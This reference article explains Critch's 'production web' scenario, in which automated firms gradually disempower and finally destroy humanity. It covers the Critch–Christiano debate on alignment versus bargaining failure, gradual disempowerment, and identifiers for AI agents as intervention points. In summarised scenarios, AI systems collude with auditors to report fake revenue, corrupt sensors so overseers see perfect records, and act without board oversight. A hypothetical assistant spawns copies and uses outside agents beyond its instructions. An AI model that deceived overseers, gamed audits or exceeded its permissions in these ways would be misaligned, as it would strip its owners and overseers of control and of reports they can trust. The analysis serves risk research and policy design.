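# Where people could halt a harmful automated economic process that no one controls

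## A harmful economic process with no one in control

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, such as a person, a company, a government or an AI system. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, introduced the term on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post for people who study catastrophic risks from AI. In a "multipolar" world, many AI systems and their owners hold power and none dominates. Critch tells several stories of such a world in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause.

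In most of these stories, automated companies trade with one another faster and faster. People do well out of it for a time, but later the same trade ruins them. Such an economy would have no obvious off switch, because closing one company or correcting one AI system would leave the others running. Where people could still stop the process depends on what keeps it going.

### A walk to a restaurant

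Critch's first example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one walker gets distracted and wanders off, the others carry on and he soon tries to rejoin them. It is also agent-agnostic, meaning that someone has to lead but it hardly matters who. The people in front choose the route and the people behind follow, but who is in front changes as they go.

A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, or agent-agnostic without being robust. A thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature when someone opens a window, so the heating is robust, but it depends on that one device. A chain letter is agent-agnostic because anyone can forward it, but it stops spreading once enough people throw it away. A process with both properties is harder to stop, because it recovers from disturbances and other participants take over when one drops out.

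Critch points out that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it. He suspects, by analogy, that the same holds for some processes involving AI, so that aligning or shutting down individual systems or companies would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure around them all. He does not think every RAAP is bad. He endorses a proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions for AI, which would be a RAAP that protects people.

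### The production web in four versions

In the main story, version 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms turn it into "management assistants", software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can hand nearly all their work to these assistants. The software spreads through almost every industry because companies without it fall behind.

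The companies closest to full automation close deals fastest, and they form a small economy by trading with one another. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, as well as a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Critch calls this a production web, meaning a network of automated companies that supply one another and need no outside input. One of the companies develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management assistants. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of the companies, and those workers leave with generous retirement packages.

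At first this seems beneficial, because the web of companies sells people many goods at very low prices. Each company loosely aims to maximise production in its sector, but its real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned early on for productive business. Banks run by people then become too slow for the pace of trading, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts have few grounds to intervene, since the test in American competition law is mainly whether consumers are worse off (the "consumer welfare standard"), and consumers are getting plenty of goods at low prices. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies no longer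 need to keep anyone content, and they go on to exhaust the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air.

Version 1b reverses the order of events inside the firm. Coding assistants come first and take over the engineers' work, some companies use them to write negotiating software, and a management assistant arrives later. Governments then fail to regulate the companies, as in 1a, because there is no paper trail. The checks differ from 1a only inside the firm, where the first people replaced are the engineers, who could have read the code. Critch does not dwell on this difference.

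Version 1c is the most instructive for anyone who hopes to stop the process, because in it the institutions try to do so. Some banks automate to keep up, and the companies take their business to those banks. Payments therefore stay inside the banking system and leave records, but nobody at the bank is in a position to question a transfer. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their business objectives and how those objectives benefit society. National regulation then weakens, as some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and stricter countries follow or lose importance. Some people appeal for a shutdown, but officials find no way to carry one out short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Bank oversight and national regulation therefore disappear as checks, and the legal case for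 harm is as weak as before. Version 1c also gives a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, since regulators get more information than in 1a but the ending is the same.

In version 1d, people have too little time to halt the process. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin and promotes its use by releasing free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on code and can hold and spend money without managers. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because some of them run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By the end of the first year, one DAO's project is building 100,000 free houses a day, and homeowners who might have pressed for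 regulation are receiving free cars and yachts. Governments are slow to organise against the process because it has so far seemed beneficial.

In the second year, three DAOs begin to build factories that build factories, each producing five more a day. At that rate, one factory becomes about 60 million in ten days if none runs out of materials. This is the hardest part of the story to believe, and Critch takes no position on how fast such an economy could grow. But even if growth were slower, a government that needs months to agree on a response could not use a check that works only if applied within weeks.

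### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch attributes the common ending to a control loop, a feedback that brings a process back on course after a disturbance. The feedback here is competitive pressure to produce. If a company keeps people in charge of its purchasing, its deals take longer and cost more, customers and suppliers move to faster rivals, and the company either drops the policy or shrinks. Either way, the market ends up about as automated as it would have been without the policy. The same pressure acts on a bank that is slow to process payments and, in version 1c, on a country with strict rules. Critch therefore argues that one can foresee that faster processes will displace people, even without knowing whether managers or engineers will be replaced first.

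The loop's account of why competition pushes firms to automate is ordinary economics. It is much less clear why companies would end up destroying their human owners if their AI managers do what those owners want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pressed this objection in the discussion of the post.

The disaster can be described in two ways, which Critch regards as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. Each description suggests a different kind of remedy. In the first, many agents each played a part and none was chiefly responsible, so the natural remedy is to make sure that all of them have strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. In the second, competition to produce gradually removed people from control and eventually drove them extinct, so the remedy is to lower the competitive pressure to a "more tolerable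 level" and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable and arguably necessary.

Critch does not define the tolerable level. He writes that people would have to work it out for each domain of production, and would also have to find out what evidence could persuade those involved that a new arrangement is more cooperative than the old one. So a regulator cannot take a threshold from the post or use it to judge whether an existing market has already passed one. Critch says at the start that he is presenting problems before solutions, because bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. He believes the problems are tractable but does not expect to convince readers of that in the post.

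### Older and newer relatives

The idea of an economy that runs without people predates Critch's term for it. In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a car battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with algorithms and robots. An investment fund run by an algorithm then takes it over, and its batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other companies. In his smallest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade forever without anyone else wanting either product.

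Alexander himself doubted that this would happen. He reasoned that the first companies must sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on, so a loop serving nobody could form only by accident. He mentions a small accident of this kind, in which two pricing algorithms drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also thought that a superintelligent system would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. Critch cites the essay as a forerunner of his own account, which adds the emphasis on interchangeable steps. His account also relies less on accident, because competition would draw the automated companies together.

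Critch explained how in a 2023 paper with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI into six types according to who is accountable, whether the actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. It uses "diffusion of responsibility" for harm from AI for which no one is uniquely accountable, and the production web is one of its two examples. According to the paper, competition pushes a company to automate internally so that it can move faster, and to prefer fully automated trading partners because deals with them also close faster. The preference for automated partners is what links the companies into a closed web. A rule that made all large deals equally slow would remove much of the reason for that preference, which suggests a place to intervene that Alexander's version does not offer.

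Critch and Russell are also more explicit about the consequences of acting late. Once people depend on the web, the best outcome they foresee is an orderly shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. They therefore want one or more institutions to keep assessing whether humanity can still shut down or redirect what they call the algorithmic economy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general of these arguments. It claims that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI takes over the work, people lose the income from it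 and, in time, the influence that came with it. A state that taxes AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to shape both policy and opinion. None of this requires a closed web. People might stay rich but have less and less say in the economy, or they might become unable to afford land and energy.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a related warning about a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output explodes while human agency decays. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in two such gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress.

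### Where people could step in

The full process is a scenario that no one has observed. In late 2026, though, AI agents do much of the work in a number of individual businesses. (An AI agent, in the narrower sense used here, is an AI system that plans and uses tools to take actions, such as placing orders or making payments, with little supervision.) *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the start-up Andon Labs went from one vending machine to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. *No employees and prototypes within days* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes two founders in Helsinki whose agent manages the construction of a laboratory on a budget of roughly $500,000, buying the instruments and instructing the contractors.

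The company Skyfall AI has put a network of agents in charge of three small digital businesses that it bought. By Skyfall's own figures, reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), one business has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7 per cent, another's is 3 per cent below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. Two of the agents got stuck handing the same task back and forth, and a human owner still approves the most important decisions. These cases make the early steps of version 1a more plausible, but they are not evidence that a group of automated companies could survive on one another's orders.

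Critch nonetheless rates the danger high. Kulveit and colleagues quote his estimate from 2024 of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and the stories cannot confirm it. They are more useful as a map of intervention points, the steps in a process at which people could slow, redirect or stop it. Each such measure costs a company or a country something, so the control loop pushes against all of them. In order, from the companies themselves to the supplies they run on, they are:

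1. The participants: people correct or shut down a particular AI system or company.
2. Identification and monitoring: people establish which agent made a deal and on whose behalf, and keep the trail that auditors lose in version 1a.
3. Human sign-off: a named person approves a transfer of resources before it takes effect.
4. Liability: a court makes someone pay for the harm, which requires the legal case that cheap goods make so hard to bring.
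5. Automatic halts and delays: a market slows or pauses without waiting for an official to decide, and people gain some of the time they lack in version 1d.
6. Payments, computing and power: suppliers or governments cut off what the companies need in order to run.

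## Why stopping or aligning one participant may not be enough

Closing a harmful company, or correcting the AI system that runs it, is the most direct response, but its customers will still want what it sold, and its rivals will usually sell it to them. If a regulator closes an automated steelmaker, the robot factories that bought its steel order from another steelmaker, and total production may hardly fall.

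Much the same happens if the company stays open but its owners make its software more careful. A less careful rival can accept any deal the company now turns down to protect people.

### How much business the rivals take over

The small model below is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let the reinvestment ratio, R, be the resources that a web has for its next round of production divided by the resources it used in this one. The web grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Now suppose that a government stops a share q of the firms, all of them typical, and that the remaining firms take over a share c of the stopped firms' business. This c is the replacement rate. The web loses q of its business and recovers cq, so the net loss is q(1 − c) and the ratio becomes:

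R(1 − q(1 − c))

Suppose the web grows by 20 per cent a round (R = 1.2) and the government closes 30 per cent of the firms (q = 0.3). If the remaining firms take over 90 per cent of the lost business (c = 0.9), the ratio is 1.164, so the web still grows by 16.4 per cent a round. If they take over none of it (c = 0), the ratio is 0.84 and the web shrinks. The web shrinks only if they take over less than about 44 per cent of the lost business.

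In practice c falls as more firms close, because the remaining firms can take over orders only if they have the machines and materials to fill them. Suppose there are 100 equal firms, each working at 90 per cent of capacity. If ten close, the other 90 can just replace the lost output by working at full capacity, so c is 1. If 30 close, the other 70 can replace only about a quarter of it, and with R = 1.2 the ratio drops to about 0.93. A formula with c fixed at 0.9 would predict that the web grows by 8 per cent even after every firm in it has closed, so a fixed c is suitable only when few firms close.

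However, spare capacity limits the rivals only until they build more, and a single round of closures has only a temporary effect. Suppose that 30 per cent of the firms close, nobody replaces them in that round, and the survivors then resume growing by 20 per cent. One round later, the web is slightly larger than before the closures (0.84 × 1.2 = 1.008). The government would have to keep closing firms or keep new ones from opening.

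The formula treats firms as interchangeable, so it doesn't cover a supplier with no substitute. If one firm makes a component that every robot needs, closing it stops every robot factory once stocks run out, even if it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the web's business. A process is agent-agnostic only at the steps where somebody else can take over. A government that wants to halt a web by removing participants should therefore look for steps where a replacement would take years, though there may be few of them.

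### What a company loyal to its owners would do

Fixing some companies may achieve little while others stay as they are, because the others can replace them. This doesn't settle what would happen if every company ran on AI that did what its owners wanted, which Critch and Christiano argued about at length in the comments on Critch's post. Christiano calls an AI system aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. The commenters use "single-single alignment" for aligning one system with one principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

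Christiano accepted much of Critch's economics, including that an aligned company would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as it could. But he asked when such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition may determine how much companies produce and reinvest, but not what people do with the proceeds. He went through the story looking for the decision at which things go wrong. He asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain to the board where the market was heading. He also asked why, if food and oxygen ran short, machines that can secure electricity for factories would not put the same effort into keeping their owners alive. He concluded that the systems in the story could serve their principals much better, know this and do not care. On his reading, the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that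 individual systems are misaligned.

Critch replied with an account of how a board loses control of its company. At first the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive and correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to act without them. It warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. All the boards wish the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as an obstacle. He calls the result a bargaining failure, in which companies agree on simple aims such as producing more but not on complicated ones such as safeguarding human values. Companies that plan to use their resources only to acquire more then tend to outcompete those that want something else.

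Christiano considers this chief executive a central example of misalignment. Alignment research exists to prevent systems that do good things only while someone can check, and otherwise take actions that they know will lead to their owners' deaths.

The disagreement was partly about words. Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, while Critch meant a matter of degree. He warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to companies only if small errors multiply and nobody corrects them. Board meetings provided such a correction, so the comparison applies mainly after the boards have stopped holding them.

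Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends mainly on how much work a meeting of this kind takes. If a small team can hold one in a couple of days, a system that needs such meetings is only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why boards drop them. If each one takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects these checks to become much harder as AI becomes more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

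### How fast a cautious owner falls behind

Christiano also estimated the effect of competitive pressure. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of income, while a more cautious one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on a safe and comfortable life. He estimated that the cautious owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If anything, that looks too pessimistic. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income saved, the cautious owner loses a little under a third of their share and becomes about 6,900 times richer. Christiano added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers.

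Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he worried about the early period, when ignoring human values might bring a larger advantage. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve those values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency develops inside one and makes it more productive. To keep up, the other lets a similar subculture develop, and no single change is large enough to make the leaders negotiate.

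Christiano asked what made the subculture more productive, given that people who care about human flourishing can also invest. Critch answered that cautious investors would often find it easiest to invest in the efficient companies or copy them, and that those companies would cooperate well because they all want the same simple thing. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that an American widget maker that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it, so he saw no reason why the two countries' widget industries should cooperate better than the countries themselves. Critch replied that highly automated companies might negotiate more creatively, and that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. Christiano's argument is stronger on this point, because Critch's reply does not show that companies would give up profit to increase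 total production.

Critch and Christiano were partly talking about different kinds of competition. Critch's control loop acts on companies and their orders, while Christiano's calculation is about owners and their wealth. A company whose prices are 4 per cent higher can lose most of its business quickly, because a buyer with two suppliers may give the whole order to the cheaper one. An investor who saves 4 per cent less falls behind slowly. Careful companies could therefore disappear while careful owners, with shares in the careless companies, became very rich. Those owners would be safe only as long as the companies kept paying and obeying them, which depends on alignment and property law.

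Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies in his story and wrote that he should have used "bargaining failure" in more places. He also agreed that better alignment techniques would help at any given date. Christiano conceded that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. He also doubted that commercial incentives would produce safe levels of alignment, because many users would be reasonably happy with a system that keeps the board content and passes its audits.

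Critch and Christiano still disagreed about where an extra researcher would do the most good. Critch preferred work on bargaining and cooperation because he expected technology companies to keep trying to make AI systems do what the companies want. Christiano preferred work on alignment because he thought few people were doing it yet and a field is hard to build quickly. Another commenter also favored alignment, reasoning that people with aligned AI could ask it to design the cooperative systems.

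### Christiano's version of the disaster

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano published in April 2021, ends much like Critch's story, but Christiano told Critch that every machine in his own version is misaligned. In Christiano's story, AI systems run factories, design robots and manage investments, and people soon cannot judge the designs or the reasoning. They judge by results instead, and they see their accounts grow, the products sell, and their cities stay safe in war games.

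Some of the systems cheat, as when a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme or a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. Engineers respond by penalising any result that later proves false, adding cameras and auditing the auditors. Each fix works, but it trains the machines to avoid outcomes that people would notice and dislike, which are not quite the same as bad outcomes. Machines also come to build and run the sensors, and they eventually corrupt them, so the records look perfect even though the people are dead or powerless.

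Long before that, people in Christiano's story still understand enough to shut everything down. They could scrap the new factories or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. No country does, because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can produce convincing forecasts of this. Stopping one participant therefore fails in this story as well, even when that participant is the United States.

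Christiano disagrees with Critch about the remedy. He holds that changing the motives of individual systems would have averted the disaster, because none of the machines in his story was trying to help people and failing because of the others. When Critch pressed him on the causes, though, he said that deals made in time or a sufficiently competent world government could also have prevented it, and these are the kind of remedies Critch wants. The story is not Christiano's main forecast, since in it alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects.

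### Roles and market structure

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, reserves "agent-agnostic" for settings in which roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than facts about particular agents do. To understand a failure of this kind, he looks at the whole market: whether it has monopolies or unions, what role regulation plays, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. He thinks particular forms of market failure are the most likely path to disaster, and that governments might need new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies.

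If an order stops one company, another company can take over its role. A rule for everyone in that role, such as every company that settles payments, also binds the replacement, at least within the country that makes the rule.

Gilbert's remedy is harder to assess. If a government breaks up a dominant company, it creates several that can replace one another, so the replacement rate may rise. A monopoly gives the government a single place to intervene, but it also has more money to resist with and a better chance of capturing its regulator. In Critch's account, antitrust law stops boards from agreeing to slow down. A law that broke up monopolies but allowed safety agreements might satisfy both men, though competitors could also use such agreements to hide price fixing.

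### The chances to stop a slow process

If a production web takes years to form, people have many chances to stop it and would have to miss them all for it to continue. A commenter on Critch's post argued that the slow versions of the story therefore need "a certain amount of stupidity and lack of coordination" over a long period. The commenter knew of no exact historical parallel, but considered the response to COVID-19, the approach of the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis close. The fast versions need less of both because things go wrong before anyone can react. The commenter still took the slow versions seriously because extra time helps even more against a single rogue AI system, so if change is slow, failures among many systems could make up most of the remaining risk.

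Another commenter stressed that only a few governments would have to act. At the time, the United States and China had economies of more than $20 trillion and $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and they held an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest about the danger, their leaders would have a selfish reason to force a slowdown. The commenter acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers.

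Critch put the chance at 10 per cent or more that, this century, two or more cultures will progressively give up control of their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a single power or system taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. The 10 per cent figure is well below the 50 per cent he gave in 2024 for a similar outcome, and neither estimate adds to the argument that such an outcome could happen.

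A process that lasts many years also offers fewer chances to stop it than one might expect. Cheap goods hide the harm at first, and later people may depend on the companies that cause it. A government can realistically act only after the evidence is convincing and before stopping the process would cause unbearable hardship. A slower process gives the government more time only if the evidence appears before people become dependent. In Critch's stories it appears afterwards, but he wrote them to show how things could go wrong. In a real economy, smaller accidents might give a warning much earlier.

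### Whether society can drift although its AI systems are aligned

Kulveit and colleagues go further than Critch did in his exchange with Christiano, arguing that institutions can faithfully follow their own goals while society as a whole moves away from what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, one of them again traces this to economies and states no longer needing human thinking. In their 2025 position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, the team write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If they are right, Christiano's remedy might not be enough even if it worked on every system.

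*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is much closer to Christiano's view. It accepts that people would lose their wages, but argues that some of them would own capital, which aligned AI could invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. The likely result is that a few people hold most of the wealth, which is bad but does not disempower everyone. The paper also questions how the dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose control while truthful AI was telling them that it was happening. It guesses that such a loss with alignment solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment, but admits that this guess rests on a couple of days' reading and thinking.

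Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with aligned AI if the word means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He agrees that it cannot happen if "aligned" means that the AI carries out what humanity would want after full reflection. So the two sides disagree more about the kind of alignment that developers might achieve than about the most demanding kind.

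Kulveit also doubts that owning capital would protect people. Property and taxation depend on states to enforce them, so people without wages would rely on the state more than they do now. He expects institutions to align AI with themselves rather than with the person nominally in charge. His example is the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the king's name. Kings once had a large say in how that revenue was collected and used, but the king now has very little.

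Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power subtly and seamlessly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and opponents later overthrew James II. The example therefore fits an open struggle better than an unnoticed drift, but it still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a formal title can outlast the power that came with it.

In a separate discussion of the paper, an opponent argued that selfishness would be enough protection, because shareholders and directors want to keep their power. They would vote against arrangements that take it from them, even without coordinating with anyone else.

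One of the paper's defenders replied with a simple model of two competing teams of people and AI. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same, but only if humans are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicts that team A will survive but its people will no longer be in power.

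The two-team model's result depends on its survival rule. The weaker team loses everything, so keeping people in charge is fatal even if it weakens a team only slightly. On Christiano's assumptions, team B would just end up with a somewhat smaller share. A war between countries could resemble the two-team model, and so could a market in which the fastest bidder wins every order. Ownership under reliable courts is closer to what Christiano describes. Christiano already grants that the harsher kind of competition reaches companies, so Kulveit and colleagues would strengthen their case most by showing that it also reaches the owners and officials who could halt the process.

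The critic found one version of gradual disempowerment more convincing than expected. In it, developers build AI that does not seize power but remains somewhat misaligned. To compete at all, people have to use systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value to the systems' own ends. Companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and many customers prefer flattery anyway. The critic doubts that this halfway state would last, because millions of very capable AI systems would be working on alignment for years. Either their progress would speed up further progress, or they would turn out to be too misaligned to help.

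Commenters on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* discuss a more specific technical remedy, corrigible AI. One says such a system would work as part of its user, like a pair of prosthetic legs, whereas an independent agent is more like someone who carries the user around. The commenter concedes that the idea is still conceptual, and another notes that the paper does not accept it as a solution. Even if corrigible AI worked, companies that adopted it could lose business to those still using less obedient systems.

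## Identifying AI agents and monitoring their transactions

A rule that binds every company in a given role, such as settling payments, works only if officials can tell which deals AI agents make and for whom. Keeping the paper trail that disappears in version 1a of Critch's story would not stop a production web by itself. But people who must approve transfers need it, as do courts deciding who pays and officials deciding when to pause a market.

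*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, meaning one running copy with its own user and history, much as a tail number identifies a particular aircraft. Copies of the same model can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The identifier would link to information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and any agents that created it or that it created. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider set of tools that such identifiers need, including ways to tie an agent to a legal person and separate channels for agents' traffic.

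Ordinary logins are not enough to identify AI agents and monitor their transactions. A hotel-booking service can recognise the account behind a request, but its access token does not link that agent's bookings to its purchases elsewhere. Such tokens also do not apply when two agents deal directly with each other.

### From a credential to a searchable record

Suppose a purchasing agent at an automated steelmaker orders ore from a mining company. Before an investigator can connect this order with others, someone has to issue the agent a credential and tie it to a legally responsible person or company. The agent has to show the credential to the mining company, and both companies have to log the order under that credential. Someone then has to pool the logs and search them.

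An AI company that runs an agent for a customer can easily issue it a credential by generating an identifier at the start of each session. The identifier also has to work outside that company's systems, so *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one provider's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors cryptographically unique identifiers because no central provider has to assign them.

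Copying makes agents harder to identify. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) gives a copied agent its own identifier, because the copy diverges from its parent over time. Chan and colleagues (2024) also propose linking some kinds of copy to the original, but they concede that a user can avoid the link by pasting the old agent's inputs into a new one. People who run agents on their own computers have no provider to issue a credential, so Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

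The next step is to tie the credential to a person or company, much as banks identify their customers under "know your customer" rules. A company's name may not lead to a person, though. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Delaware and Wyoming let people set up a limited liability company without naming its owners. The US Treasury also exempts companies created in the United States from its requirement to report who owns them. Even honest users have some reason to keep their agents hard to trace, because they risk liability for what the agents do.

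The mining company has to know that the agent's credential is genuine. An attacker could alter the credential in transit, forge one in a trusted issuer's name, or attach somebody else's genuine credential to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures offer reasonable protection against alteration and forgery, and existing standards can bind a credential to a particular output. These measures don't help if the issuer is careless. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One researcher found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

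The mining company may also prefer not to check who is buying. Checking takes time and can lose a sale, and a seller who never asked can later plead ignorance. In some trades both sides want secrecy. For these reasons, Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough. They would require agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them, though a business that turns away unidentified agents may lose sales to a less careful rival.

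The log is technically the easiest part. In Arbel and colleagues' scheme, a company's main AI system holds a master key and issues tokens that grant other systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Each action carries a signature, so an investigator can trace it through the token to the master key and the owner. Payment standards have moved in a similar direction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a digital "mandate" recording what the agent may buy.

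Such a record shows that the steelmaker authorised the order, but not whether the ore will end up in somebody's car or in another mining robot. An investigator would need to know this to recognise a production web.

### Agents that create or hire other agents

An agent can split a job among other agents, and a record that covers only one of them may look innocent. In an example from a 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, a person sets up an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different AI companies, to make calls. If every sub-agent's identifier links to its parent, the police can trace one victim's call back to the user. This method fails if some of the sub-agents run on the user's own machine or at companies that do not issue identifiers. The telephone company could respond by connecting only agents that present an identifier.

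The agents an AI system hires are harder to trace than the ones it creates. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, queries a rival company's model for advice and sends out small open-source agents, which consult an outside service called MeshBoost. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, every surviving system reports that it stayed within its instructions, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

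Signed tokens would solve much of this problem. All the agents that the assistant created would trace back to one user. MeshBoost would not, because it is a separate business with its own owner, linked to the assistant by a contract. An investigator who follows contracts reaches a new owner at every step, and none of them is responsible for the whole chain. The companies in a production web would mostly be linked by contracts too, because they buy from one another. So parent links help to catch a scammer with many helpers, but they are much less useful against a web of independent companies.

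### Which person, and which agent

The methods described so far aim at what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, the link between an AI system's action and the human behind it. "Thick" identity identifies the agent itself by dividing models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. People can then tell whether the agent in a deal today is the same one as in a deal last year.

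Arbel and colleagues want both because people cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If a shop employee commits a violent crime on his own initiative, punishing only the shop would do little to deter the next employee. Arbel and colleagues argue that courts will likewise need to penalize AI agents directly, and that this works only if courts penalize the right one.

In one illustration, people always blame Anna for what she or her identical twin, Betty, does wrong. If Betty does not care about her sister, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as one of them prospers, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish them together. It is much harder to decide what counts as a single agent with AI. Copies of one model may share a goal or compete, agents built on different companies' models may work as a team, and an agent may keep its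 name while its owner replaces the model, the instructions and the memory one after another. Researchers also cannot read an agent's goals directly, so they have to infer them from behaviour.

To avoid the problem, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Identified people would own it, AI systems would run it, and a public registry would list its owners and the keys that prove who may act for it. Anything done with those keys would legally be the company's act, whichever AI system did it. The AI systems in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Companies that shared control badly would waste their assets and fail. The surviving companies would therefore behave like coherent agents, without any official having to look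 inside them.

This theory predicts the effects of competition from how ordinary firms behave. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that run on code, which is a step towards A-corps, although Arbel and colleagues reject the anonymity that usually comes with such organisations. Still, an A-corp closely resembles a company in Critch's production web, because it trades without continuous human oversight and competition rewards it for holding on to resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax A-corps, keep them out of critical sectors or limit their size until they have earned trust. These measures depend on governments staying willing and able to impose them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

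The registry would be valuable for monitoring even if the theory about goals is wrong. Knowing the owner is of limited use when no owner has broken the law, but a lasting company number would let analysts add up a company's trades over months.

### Harm that appears only in the aggregate

Most proposals for agent identifiers are for incidents with a victim and a culprit, such as a fraud or a break-in. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues explicitly leaves out more diffuse effects, such as widespread unemployment. The harm from a production web would also be diffuse. The order for ore, the sale of steel to a robot factory and the sale of robots back to the mine are all lawful, so a court or bank that examined each transaction separately would find nothing wrong. The harm would come from the growth of the whole circuit and from the land, water and energy it takes away from people.

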